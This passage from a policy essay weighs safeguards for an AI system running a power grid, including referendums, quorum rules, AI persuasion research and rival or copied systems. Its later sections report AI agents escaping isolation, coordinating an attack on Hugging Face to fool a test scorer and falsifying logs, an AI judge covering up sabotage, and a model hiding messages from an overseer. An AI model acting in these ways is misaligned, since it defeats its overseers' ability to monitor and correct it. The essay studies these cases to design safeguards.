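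The owner's contract with its supplier can still prevent the owner from taking back control. CISA recommends contracts that state when AI features can be switched off and leave that choice with the operator. It also suggests asking whether the product can work on the owner's premises without a constant connection to the supplier. A legislature could go further and void any clause that charges the owner for a suspension the regulator has ordered. The regulator should also read the payment terms, because a contract that pays the supplier for each automatic switching operation would still give the supplier a reason to resist manual shifts.

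### When nobody can do without the system

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more broadly that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. As AI systems take over those roles, through replacements that each look sensible at the time, people gradually lose this leverage. The loss may become irreversible even if no AI system ever seizes power.

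This could happen to the grid without anyone breaking the rules above. Because the AI system reacts faster than engineers, the owner runs the lines closer to their limits and postpones building new ones. Factories move in and use the extra power. Five years later the engineers are as skilled as ever, but the network carries more power than any human crew could manage. Parliament can still withdraw the AI system's authority by a simple majority, but no sane majority would vote to do so while the grid depends on the system.

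One reply is that people already depend on things they can't give up, such as electricity, and mostly live better for it. On this view, they need to be able to correct or replace a particular system, but not to return to an earlier way of life. This is a fair point, and it suggests that the owner should keep its own engineers and have a second supplier's system ready. But a replacement would take time to install, and it would help less if it had the same faults.

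Another reply is that reliable AI systems could help people notice and resist the loss of control. That may be true, but it assumes the systems are trustworthy and someone acts on their warnings. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is also hard to test, because it concerns whole societies over many years. A regulator doesn't have to settle it to deal with the grid, where engineers can measure dependence.

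The regulator could determine each year how much load the engineers and simple relays can carry safely without the AI system. If they can manage 900 megawatts and the AI system makes 1,050 possible, the owner could sell the extra 150 only to customers who agree to lose power when the system's authority ends. An aluminium smelter would be a poor choice, but a cold store that can stay cold for a few hours might accept these terms for a lower price. The owner would earn less from the extra capacity than it had hoped, but parliament could withdraw the system's authority on any day of the year without blacking out a town.

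## Putting an expansion to a popular vote

Drills can show whether people are able to take the grid back from an AI system, but not whether the region wants to hand over control. The most direct way to find out is a referendum, though its rules can matter as much as public opinion. In August 2025, a proposal in Taiwan to run a nuclear plant failed even though 74% of valid votes supported it. In November 2026, another nuclear proposal there passed with 62%.

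### What kind of vote

A *binding* referendum obliges the government to act on the result, while an *advisory* one only informs it. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. In 2018 Taiwanese voters repealed a clause that required the island's nuclear plants to close by 2025. This removed the deadline, but nothing obliged the government to keep a reactor running. Two months after the vote, the economy minister said that no plant would restart or get an extension, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026).

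On paper, Taiwanese law requires the authorities to take the steps needed to carry out a major policy after it passes a referendum, and the executive may not reverse that policy for two years, as 陳 reports in *743萬票同意 廢除非核家園公投通過* (2026). But courts can protect rights against a majority. Voters backed proposals against marriage equality in 2018, and parliament legalised same-sex marriage the next year to comply with a court ruling, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan Parliament approves holding of three referendums, including on caning sex criminals* (2026).

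For the grid, a no vote could block the expansion, while a yes vote would permit it but still let the regulator refuse to license a system that later fails a test.

The law also has to specify who can call a vote. In Switzerland, every change to the constitution goes to the voters automatically, and an ordinary law goes to them if 50,000 citizens sign a petition. A region could automatically hold a vote before an AI system may change the limits people have set for it, but hold one on load shedding only if 5% of residents ask for it. Requiring petitions avoids votes on things nobody objects to, but it favours groups that can pay to collect signatures.

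Taiwan's legislators can also put a question to the voters without a petition. The 2025 vote was the first national referendum to begin that way, and it took place only 95 days after the legislature approved it, according to the National Nuclear Abolition Action Platform's *Referendum to restart the Maanshan Nuclear Power Plant rejected*. The platform opposed the plant, but its complaint has some merit, because a majority that writes the question can word it to suit itself. An independent election commission gives some protection. Taiwan's commission accepted the nuclear question and rejected one about the death penalty that didn't comply with the Referendum Act, according to World Nuclear News's *Date set for Taiwan referendum on nuclear restart*.

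A national vote can also hide what the people nearest to the risk want. In Pingtung County, where the nuclear plant stands, 57% of valid votes in 2025 were in favour, well below the national share. For the grid, the natural electorate is everyone whose supply the system could cut. Switzerland requires constitutional changes to win a double majority, in most of its cantons as well as among voters overall. On the grid, only districts that would suffer more than their share of the cuts need a separate say.

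### A large majority that lost

In August 2025, voters decided whether the Maanshan plant should "continue operating" if the responsible authority found "no safety concerns" (English wording from Lee, 2025, *Referendum on extending No. 3 nuclear power plant operation defeated*). The question tied public approval to a technical finding that nobody had made yet. The chairman of Taipower, the state electricity company, argued in a debate that the vote was premature because nobody had defined or resolved the "safety concerns". The word "continue" was also out of date, since the plant's last reactor had shut down in May.

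Lee reports 4.34 million yes votes and 1.51 million no votes, on a turnout of 29.53%. To pass under Taiwanese law, a proposal needs more yes votes than no votes, and yes votes from at least a quarter of eligible voters, which was 5,000,523 people. Only 21.7% of eligible voters voted yes, about 659,000 too few.

Pingtung's magistrate took the abstentions of 14 million people as a rejection of nuclear energy, while the chairman of the party that had proposed the vote saw growing acceptance in the yes share, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan’s vote to switch on nuclear power falls short*. Some people may just have been tired of voting. Li, Ho and Chen note in *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan’s Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum* that a major recall election had taken place less than a month earlier.

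A poll from early August, which used the ballot's wording, makes the magistrate's reading hard to believe. It found that 66% agreed with the proposal and 22% disagreed, so 75% of those who took a side were in favour, almost exactly the same share as in the vote itself. The poll did not predict how many people would care enough to vote.

The November 2026 vote was held on the same day as local elections, and turnout reached 62.79%. Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) attributes the outcome to the higher turnout. Yes votes rose by 71% to 7.43 million, while no votes tripled to 4.56 million. This vote looks like a better measure of public opinion than the earlier one, because many more opponents took part. The Central Election Commission was due to confirm the count on 4 December, according to NOWnews' *743萬同意票衝破雙門檻！廢除非核家園過關 12/4正式公告* (2026).

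The comparison is imperfect because the question had changed. The new one asked whether voters supported using nuclear power "to revitalise the economy" as a means of abolishing the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. A voter who wanted nuclear power for climate reasons but doubted it would help the economy much could not answer accurately.

Neither vote decided what would happen to the plant. The legislature had already changed the licensing law in May 2025, so Taipower applied to restart Maanshan even though the first vote had failed. The regulator finished its review of the plan two months before the second vote, as World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) reported. Taipower still has to complete safety inspections, and the economy minister has said the plant could restart as soon as 2028. A referendum clause for the grid should therefore state what a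 no vote forbids and for how long. It might require the owner to wait two years before asking again, unless further tests gave voters something new to consider.

### How a quorum rewards staying at home

A *quorum* is a minimum turnout, or a minimum number of yes votes, that a referendum needs to pass. Suppose 1,000 people may vote and the law requires a turnout of 50%. If 480 vote yes and 30 vote no, turnout is 51% and the proposal passes. If the 30 opponents stay at home, turnout is 48% and it fails, so opponents who make up only 3% of the electorate can block the proposal by not voting.

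Let *E* be the number of eligible voters, *Y* the yes votes, *N* the no votes and *q* the turnout quorum. The proposal passes if

*Y* > *N* and *Y* + *N* ≥ *qE*.

Every no vote helps to meet the second condition, so opponents who expect to lose should stay at home whenever *Y* is below *qE* but *Y* + *N* is not. A boycott also weakens the secrecy of the ballot, because neighbours can guess that anyone who goes to the polling station is voting yes.

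Something like this happened in Lithuania in 2008, when 91.4% of valid votes favoured keeping the Ignalina nuclear plant running. Turnout was 48.4%, below the required 50%, so the result was invalid. If about 42,000 more people had voted no, the yes result would have been valid. Lithuania held the vote on the same day as a parliamentary election, so combining the two doesn't guarantee a high turnout.

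A quorum of yes votes works differently. If *a* is the required share of the electorate, the proposal passes when

*Y* > *N* and *Y* ≥ *aE*.

A vote against the proposal can't help it pass under this rule, so opponents gain nothing by staying at home. The fourth row of the table scales Taiwan's 2025 result down to 1,000 voters.

| Votes out of 1,000 | No quorum | 50% turnout | 25% yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
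| 480 yes, 30 no | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 480 yes, 0 no | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 260 yes, 245 no | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 217 yes, 76 no | Passes | Fails | Fails |

A yes quorum of 25% makes sense because a proposal that wins at exactly 50% turnout has the votes of just over a quarter of the electorate. Replacing a turnout quorum with a yes quorum half its size therefore keeps the minimum level of support the same and removes the reward for a boycott. Opponents might still prefer a quiet campaign, because a loud one could bring out supporters, but in 2025 Taiwan's president openly urged people to vote no.

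A high yes quorum comes close to a ban on expansion. Taiwan's constitutional amendments need approval from three quarters of the legislature, then yes votes from more than half of all eligible voters. A proposal to lower the voting age missed the popular vote threshold in 2022 even though the major parties supported it, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan legislative committee clears bill lowering voting age to 18* (2026). The 2026 nuclear proposal would also have missed this threshold, since only 37% of the electorate voted yes.

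A yes quorum of 25%, with the vote held on the day of an ordinary election, seems about right for expanding the grid system's authority, since wrongly granting it is likely to do more harm than wrongly refusing it. A vote to withdraw the authority should have no quorum. If it did, the system could stay in control because most people didn't vote.

### Before or after the technical review

Austria built its first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf, before it asked the voters. On 5 November 1978, 50.47% of them rejected the law that would have let the plant start, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. It had cost around 5.2 billion schillings and never ran. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than against the reactor.

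A result that close could easily have gone the other way in a different week, but it lasted. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and attempts to lift the ban faded after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. A narrow result can evidently hold if the losing side accepts it. Still, Austria could have avoided the waste by holding the vote before construction began in 1972.

A government can redesign a proposal that voters reject, as Switzerland did with electronic identity. In March 2021, 64% of voters rejected a law under which private companies would have issued the identities. Under the revised law, the state issues them and people keep the data on their own phones. It passed in September 2025 with 50.4% of the vote. Many voters had apparently objected to the first design more than to the idea, which supports putting a specific arrangement on the ballot rather than a general principle.

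The narrow Swiss vote for an electronic identity is easier for the losing side to accept because nobody has to use one. But if an AI system controls the grid's switching, a household can't opt out while its neighbours on the same line stay in. The length of the authority could therefore depend on the result, so that a yes vote below 55% gives the system one year and a larger one gives it three.

The grid's owner should finish the technical review before the vote, because most of it costs little while the system only advises. During the review, the system builds up its record, engineers practise taking over, and the regulator publishes the results. The owner should connect the system to the switches, sell the extra capacity or change its staffing only if voters approve the expansion. If they reject it, the owner loses what it spent on some tests and drills, which is far less than the cost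 of a finished power station.

Holding the vote after the review gives the owner an advantage, since it can campaign on the regulator's approval. The regulator should therefore publish both what it established and what it could not, such as the chance of a region-wide blackout.

### A ballot question for the grid

Suppose residents have collected enough signatures for a vote on load shedding, and the owner suggests this wording:

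> Do you agree that the grid should use modern AI to prevent blackouts, once experts have confirmed that it is safe?

Almost everyone is against blackouts, and the question doesn't mention that the system would cause some small ones. It also leaves out who the experts are, what "safe" means and when the permission ends. A second draft is better:

> Should the AI system that advises the grid's control room be allowed to cut off up to 4,000 customers at a time, for up to 30 minutes, without an engineer's approval?

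The election commission could test the question's clarity by showing it to 200 residents and asking each of them what would change if yes won. If fewer than 180 can explain the change, the commission should rewrite the question.

The scope has a hole. The system could cut off one group of 4,000 customers, then another, until half the region was dark, without ever disconnecting more than 4,000 "at a time". It could also reconnect a street after 30 minutes and cut it off again a minute later. And the question has no end date, so a yes could last for decades. A third draft repairs these faults:

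> Should the AI system that advises the grid's control room be allowed, until 31 May 2030, to cut off customers without an engineer's approval? It could never leave more than 4,000 customers without power at once, or any customer for more than 30 minutes a day.

The end date falls in a mild month, when engineers can most easily take over. A short note under the question could explain that if voters say no, engineers would keep approving every disconnection. It should also explain that the regulator could suspend the system at once and that parliament could end its authority by a simple majority. The third draft is longer than most ballot questions, and some people won't read to the end, but that seems better than having them approve something they haven't seen.

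### Whether voters should decide

The main argument for a vote is that an expansion needs the people's consent. John Locke argued in 1689 that a legislature can't pass its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people only lent it that power. Operating switches isn't lawmaking, but similar reasoning underlies referendums on transferring powers to international bodies. The argument is that members of parliament shouldn't permanently give away powers that voters lent them for a term of a few years.

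The argument from consent is stronger the harder a transfer of authority is to undo. Few people mind when governments license private companies to run essential services without asking the voters, but a later government can take back a licence. If the grid system's authority expires on a fixed date and engineers can take over on any day before then, a vote in parliament is probably enough. A popular vote is much easier to justify when a system would be allowed to change its own limits, because nobody can tell in advance how far that power will extend.

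The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, applied the idea of consent to AI development itself in its October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Like Taiwan's 2025 ballot, it asks for something like a safety finding together with popular approval, but it does not say how to measure either.

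Polls are the cheapest way to measure public buy-in. In a survey of 2,000 US adults that the institute released the same month, 64% thought that developers should not create superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never create it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The sponsor takes a side in the debate, the survey is now more than a year old, and it included no question about power grids. Poll respondents also don't have to live with the consequences of their answers. But the United States has no national referendum, so anyone who wants to show public buy-in there would have to rely on polls, elections and state votes.

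Voters can decide whether faster switching is worth the risk that the system will cut off a street by mistake. Engineers can estimate how often that will happen, but they have no special authority on how much of that risk people are prepared to accept. Critics of a popular vote say that the subject is too technical. Most voters can't judge whether a relay will stop an overload, but neither can most members of parliament, and the ballot can leave that question out.

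Voters' lack of information is a harder problem. One vote among 200,000 almost never changes the result, so a busy person has little reason to spend an evening reading test reports. A randomly selected citizens' panel can do some of that work for other voters. The election commission might draw 100 residents by lot, balance them by age and district, and pay them for several weekends. They would question the owner, the regulator and critics, watch an unannounced takeover drill, and write a page of the best reasons on each side to be sent to every household. Oregon has used small panels of this kind since 2010 to write statements for its voters' pamphlet.

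The panel shouldn't replace the vote. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen members support the expansion, support among equally well-informed residents could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Voters also don't always follow a panel. An Irish citizens' assembly recommended changing the country's abortion law, and voters approved a change by a two-thirds majority in 2018. Another assembly recommended changes to the constitution's articles on family and care, but in 2024 voters rejected the government's versions by large margins.

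Frequent referendums tire voters, as Taiwan's crowded voting schedule in the summer of 2025 suggests. The law should therefore require votes on only a short list of powers and schedule those votes for ordinary election days. But candidates and parties will then dominate the campaign, and a question about an AI system's authority over the power grid may get very little attention.

People outside the voting area are the hardest group to include. A switching error can spread to a neighbouring region whose residents had no vote, but extending the vote to everyone on a connected network could take in half a continent. It is more practical to let the neighbouring regulator block any switching that could affect lines on its side of the border. People who depend on a ventilator at home can vote but will always lose, so a rule that no majority can waive should protect their supply.

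### Persuasion by AI

The campaign before a vote on an AI system's authority could itself involve AI systems. To test how persuasive current models are, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the main experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Other participants had a neutral chat for comparison.

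The AI models beat every group of people, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and chosen the topics themselves.

| Human persuaders | Preparation or experience | AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | The best tenth from a four-round contest | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |
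| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then studied their own transcripts and saw what the AI would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

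The likely explanation is the quantity of information. At full speed the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a partner gave them false information. People who knew less about an issue also moved further towards the AI's side, which matters for the grid because few voters know anything about load shedding.

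One experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. However, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the policy experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

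The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk, and the experiments measured ratings rather than votes. But small effects could still decide a close referendum. Suppose 100,000 people plan to vote on the grid, with 51,000 against and 49,000 in favour. The owner needs 1,001 opponents to switch sides. If one in ten switches after a conversation, that takes about 10,000 conversations, or 58 weeks of full-time work for one canvasser. An AI system could hold them all in one evening, if 10,000 opponents were willing to talk. In the experiments, 48% of initial opponents supported the proposal after talking to an AI, so one in ten may be a cautious estimate, but getting people to talk would be much harder outside a paid study.

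Because the effect fades, a campaign in the last fortnight could also win a yes vote that many voters no longer agree with by the time the system takes over. An expiry date on the expansion limits the harm from such a result.

Rules on campaigning should cover the system, its operator and its supplier separately:

- The system under review, and any other copy of the same model, may not discuss the vote with residents.
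- The operator may publish test results and answer questions, but may not use customers' payments or its billing app to campaign.
- If the supplier also runs a public chatbot, auditors ask it about the vote from both sides and publish the answers.
- Any registered campaign that uses AI to talk to voters keeps its messages short, at human speed, and gives the election commission a full log.

The third rule addresses Hackenburg and colleagues' concern that AI companies could sway a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for. The speed limit in the fourth rule is based on their results. It would apply to both supporters and opponents of the expansion, but it would be useless against anonymous accounts. Labels on AI-generated messages are easier to require, but so far researchers haven't found that they make the messages less persuasive.

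Free-speech law may rule out parts of this list. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the US Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred companies from spending money to influence most referendums. A regulator in the US might still forbid a monopoly to charge its customers for a campaign, but shareholders could pay for one. Countries that already cap referendum spending could count the cost of running AI models toward the cap.

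As a penalty, a court should be able to annul a yes result if the operator or supplier broke the rules and the margin was narrow. It should never annul a no result on those grounds, because an operator or supplier that expected to lose could then break the rules on purpose to get a second vote.

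## Governing several competing AI systems

All four safeguards are designed for a grid with one AI system, as it has had so far, with one owner, one record and one cut-off. But a country's electricity may come to depend on many copies of one model, on several models that one company runs together, or on rival companies' systems with conflicting aims. It is an open question how the safeguards should work in these cases.

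Suppose the region's southern neighbour has a separate grid with a different owner. Two lines connect the grids, and on most days the south buys power from the north. The northern AI system has met all the conditions and may shed load alone. The southern owner wants the same authority for its own system.

### Copies of one model

If the southern owner installs a copy of the northern system, its argument that the law has already approved this software would be only partly right.

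| Safeguard | Does the northern approval cover a southern copy? |
|---|---|
| Raised majority | Yes, if the same legislature approved this power for a whole class of systems |
| Track record | In part, because the model is the same but the network isn't |
| Test of taking control back | No, because the south has different engineers, relays and switches |
| Popular vote | No, because different people could lose their supply |

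The division of work suggested earlier also suits copies of a system. The legislature votes once on a class of systems, and the regulator checks each installation. The class should be defined by the power the systems are given, such as shedding load without an engineer, and not by maker or type of model.

The northern record shows little about southern heatwaves or older southern equipment, so the copy needs its own record of clean decisions in those conditions. A successor model should start a new record, as after any other update.

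Owners may want to pool their records, since ten copies of a system collect decisions ten times as fast as one, but pooling adds less evidence when the copies make the same errors. If one storm confuses all ten, the regulator learns little more than it would from a single copy. A standard correction for grouped data divides the number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of copies and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With ten copies and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 30,000 pooled decisions provide only as much evidence as about 8,100 independent ones.

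A serious fault in one copy is probably present in all of them, so the regulator may have to suspend every copy on the same day. Each grid's engineers therefore need to be able to take over without borrowing staff or power from neighbouring grids, which would be in the same position.

### The Hugging Face incident

Copies can also work together without permission. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which DeBardeleben had earlier described as the work of a single agent. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer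 worked so that they could fool it.

The 1,200 were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the test. But when the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the shared message board, and more than 90% of them quickly took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone, so a test of one isolated agent would have underestimated what they could do together.

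OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to one internal research model, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so different models cooperated. The cooperation was often clumsy. Agents got in each other's way, and one complained that another had ignored its requests to pause. They also adopted goals from one another without much checking. When one agent hesitated because an action would harm a system outside its task, another told it to proceed within six minutes.

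OpenAI was slow to recognise the problem. An internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot".

METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. Because there was so much material, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The main counts are probably about right, but smaller details may be wrong.

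The incident suggests that separate permissions are not enough for copies on the grid. If ten copies may each disconnect 4,000 customers, the regulator should plan for all ten together disconnecting 40,000. Inspectors should check whether the copies can communicate through anything they share, such as a supplier's update service. They also need records that the copies can't alter, because about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified entries, all of them small.

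The incident is much weaker evidence about how rival systems would behave. All the agents came from one developer, and many shared an interest in fooling the same scorer. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training that taught agents to delegate work to each other, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose. Systems may have less reason to cooperate if they come from competing suppliers and work for owners who compete for customers.

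### Using one model to check another

Suppose the northern owner adds a second model to check the first. DeBardeleben recommends this kind of separation, and on the grid his arrangement might work like this:

1. The *proposer*, the AI system, suggests opening a switch.
2. A critic looks at the suggestion together with the measurements behind it.
3. The *approver* lets routine actions through and sends sensitive ones to an engineer.
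4. A separate program carries out approved commands and has no access to anything else.
5. The *auditor* later reads months of records and looks for a gradual expansion of authority or a weakening of checks.

The separation prevents the component that is trying to finish a task from deciding whether its own shortcut is acceptable.

A second model is not automatically an independent check on the first. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge that read the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. He suggests rotating the roles among capable models so that fixed pairs don't develop predictable blind spots. He thinks separation is strongest when the components are built separately and have different information and permissions. The northern checker should therefore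 read its own voltage sensors instead of relying on the proposer's forecast.

How much the checker helps depends on how often both models fail on the same case. Let *p* be the failure rate of each and *ρ* the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail together. The chance that both fail is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The table shows how many errors get past both models if each fails in 1% of cases. At that rate, one model alone making 40 decisions a day would make 146 errors a year.

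| Correlation | Chance that both fail | Errors a year that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 45 |
| 0.9 | 0.90% | 132 |

An owner who assumes the models err independently expects the checker to catch 99% of errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, it catches about 69%, which is still useful. If every error made by only one model causes a disagreement, there will be about 200 disagreements a year, and an engineer has to decide which model is right each time.

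Long before language models, engineers learned to distrust the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, since people who work separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, and each program was run on a million test inputs. The programs were good, and six of them never failed. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs, far more often than independent errors would explain.

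Language models seem to have a similar weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that they often chose the same wrong option. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly reported a direct link between the two models. More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong, which is a problem for a regulator, who would want two accurate models.

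These figures matter for a checker that compares answers, because it can't detect an error when both models make the same one. They aren't estimates of *ρ*, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong.

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On seven of those, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, partly because some of the questions were flawed. So if both grid models disagree with the engineers, someone should also check whether the engineers are wrong.

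None of these studies tested models that run power grids, so a regulator should measure the correlation itself. It could give both models the same 10,000 recorded cases. If each model fails on 100 of them, the regulator should expect about one shared failure if the failures are independent, or about 31 if their correlation is 0.3. A single trial is enough to detect that difference in ordinary cases, but it would not cover rare emergencies.

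Even a diverse pair of AI systems can fail together if someone feeds both the same false measurement, or if both send commands through the same faulty program. DeBardeleben accepts this and claims only that separation increases the number of things that must go wrong before a harmful action gets through.

Several recent proposals move more of the checking outside the models. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that separate authorities each confirm one precondition for one specific act, so that nobody can reuse an old confirmation. Before the northern system cut off power to a street, the meters might confirm the overload and a health register might confirm that nobody on the street depends on a ventilator. A fixed program would then apply the rule. This works for facts that someone can look up, but not for judgments such as whether cutting off this street is better than cutting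 off the next one.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) points out that separate powers are worth having only if they can't combine to get around the rules. In its design, a human drafts the rules, two other people sign them, and no agent can edit the stored rules. In *AgentCity* (2026), agents themselves make the rules for individual tasks, software carries the tasks out, and people judge disputes and set the basic limits. That could work for budgets and deadlines, but AgentCity leaves "quality thresholds" to the agents, and on the grid such a threshold might determine how many wrong disconnections are acceptable, which people should still decide.

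### When rival systems disagree

Suppose the southern owner buys a different system from a competing supplier. One hot evening, the north is sending 300 megawatts south when a northern line begins to overheat. The northern system could relieve the line by disconnecting both lines to the south or by cutting off 40 megawatts of northern customers. Its instructions put northern customers first, so it chooses to disconnect the south. The south has only 200 megawatts in reserve and would then have to cut off 100 megawatts of its own customers, so the southern system would keep the lines connected.

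Two AI systems can come into conflict even when neither is faulty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning AI systems with different people won't prevent conflict if those people's interests differ. It distinguishes such conflict from *miscoordination*, where systems have the same goal but act in incompatible ways, and from *collusion*, where systems cooperate although people want them to compete.

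A line carries power only if the switches at both ends are closed, so either owner can cut the connection alone. Without a rule for settling disagreements, the system that chooses to disconnect always prevails. A rule favoring the choice that cuts off fewer customers would protect the south in this case, but the two systems may estimate those numbers differently, and each would have an incentive to exaggerate.

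*Coordination Among Reliability Coordinators*, a power grid standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), already covers some disagreements between the coordinators of neighbouring grids. If they disagree about whether an emergency exists, they must all act as though it does. The coordinator who identified the emergency draws up a plan, and the others must carry it out unless doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

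Erring on the side of caution makes sense for people, but an AI system might learn that declaring emergencies gives it power over its neighbour. Each declaration should therefore rest on measurements available to both grids, and an unfounded declaration should count as a failure in the system's track record. The NERC rule covers disagreement about whether an emergency exists, but not two real emergencies whose remedies conflict.

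A clause for the connecting lines might read: "Neither AI system may open or close a connecting line except under a plan that the regulators of both grids have approved. If only one grid reports an emergency, both follow that grid's plan, within the limits of safety and law. If both report emergencies and their plans conflict, the lines stay as they are until engineers from both grids decide. A relay automatically opens any line that exceeds its safe temperature." The relay protects the equipment if the engineers take too long, but it may disconnect the south when it most needs power, so the southern owner also needs a plan for losing 300 megawatts.

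Two systems can also do damage by reacting to each other. In a harmless case from 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million. On the grids, the northern system might reduce the flow, the southern one compensate, and the northern one respond again. If the systems reverse each other's commands three times in ten minutes, a rule could suspend their control of the connecting lines until engineers have reviewed the problem. Both systems should keep their other powers, because otherwise both control rooms would have to take over everything at once.

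Hammond and colleagues note that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will increasingly interact with one another. The northern system built its record while people ran the southern grid, and that record may become less relevant once a southern AI system starts making decisions in seconds. The regulators should test the two systems together before either controls a connecting line. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that agents for high-risk sectors may need testing in a sealed environment first. The Hugging Face incident shows that testers must also check that the environment is sealed.

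### Collusion and racing

Evidence from petrol stations casts doubt on whether having competing owners prevents AI systems from colluding. Many German stations began using adaptive pricing programs in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, the programs raised profit margins by 28% where only two stations competed, compared with 9% across markets with more than one station. The programs appear to have learned that matching high prices was more profitable than undercutting them.

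The two grid systems could learn something similar without exchanging messages, such as holding back spare power on hot evenings when the price is high. If they can exchange messages, inspectors may not understand everything in them. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues report, GPT-4 hid a message in ordinary text and got it past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. GPT-4 is now an old model, and researchers had told it to hide something, but more capable models did better in the experiment.

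A similar danger arises if rivals check each other's commands. Suppose the southern system rejects a northern command, and the northern system responds by rejecting more southern ones. If their owners reward them for finished work, both systems may then learn to approve almost everything. The regulator could instead score the checkers on how many planted errors they catch, and penalise needless rejections so that they don't learn to refuse everything. Engineers should still recheck a sample of the decisions.

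Owners may also race each other to give their systems wider authority. Suppose two neighbouring grids, north and south, are each deciding whether to let their AI system shed load on its own before it has a long track record. If only one does so, it can offer factories cheaper power, which earns its owner 5 million a year and costs the other owner 4 million. Each owner that moves early also faces expected blackout costs of 3 million. If the south waits, the north gains 2 million by moving early. If the south moves early, the north loses 3 million by moving too, but 4 million by waiting. The north is therefore better off moving early whatever the south does, and the same is true of the south. As a result, both move early and each loses 3 million, although neither would have lost anything if both had waited.

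A charge of more than 2 million a year on early movers would make waiting the better choice for both. Refusing all applications with short records and requiring the same record from both grids would be simpler. The regulator could also accept applications on one fixed date a year, so that being a month ahead gives no advantage. Owners would then probably lobby for a lower requirement instead.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem among AI agents in a market. Careful checks take time and money, so safer agents may lose customers to careless ones. The paper suggests safety certificates, with buyers paying more for certified agents. This may help where customers can choose, but a household can't choose which AI system controls the switching for its street.

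### Whether several systems are safer than one

One argument for having several systems is that no single supplier then controls a whole country's infrastructure, and the regulator can suspend one system while the others keep working. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect that very general abilities may first appear in networks of specialised agents. They think such a network may be easier to govern than one powerful system, because regulators can observe and slow down the exchanges between agents but can't easily read one model's internal reasoning.

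Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that this happens automatically. They propose four layers of protection: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop activity when it becomes dangerous. The layers protect people well only if they tend to fail for different reasons, so correlated failure is again a problem. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the volume of decisions.

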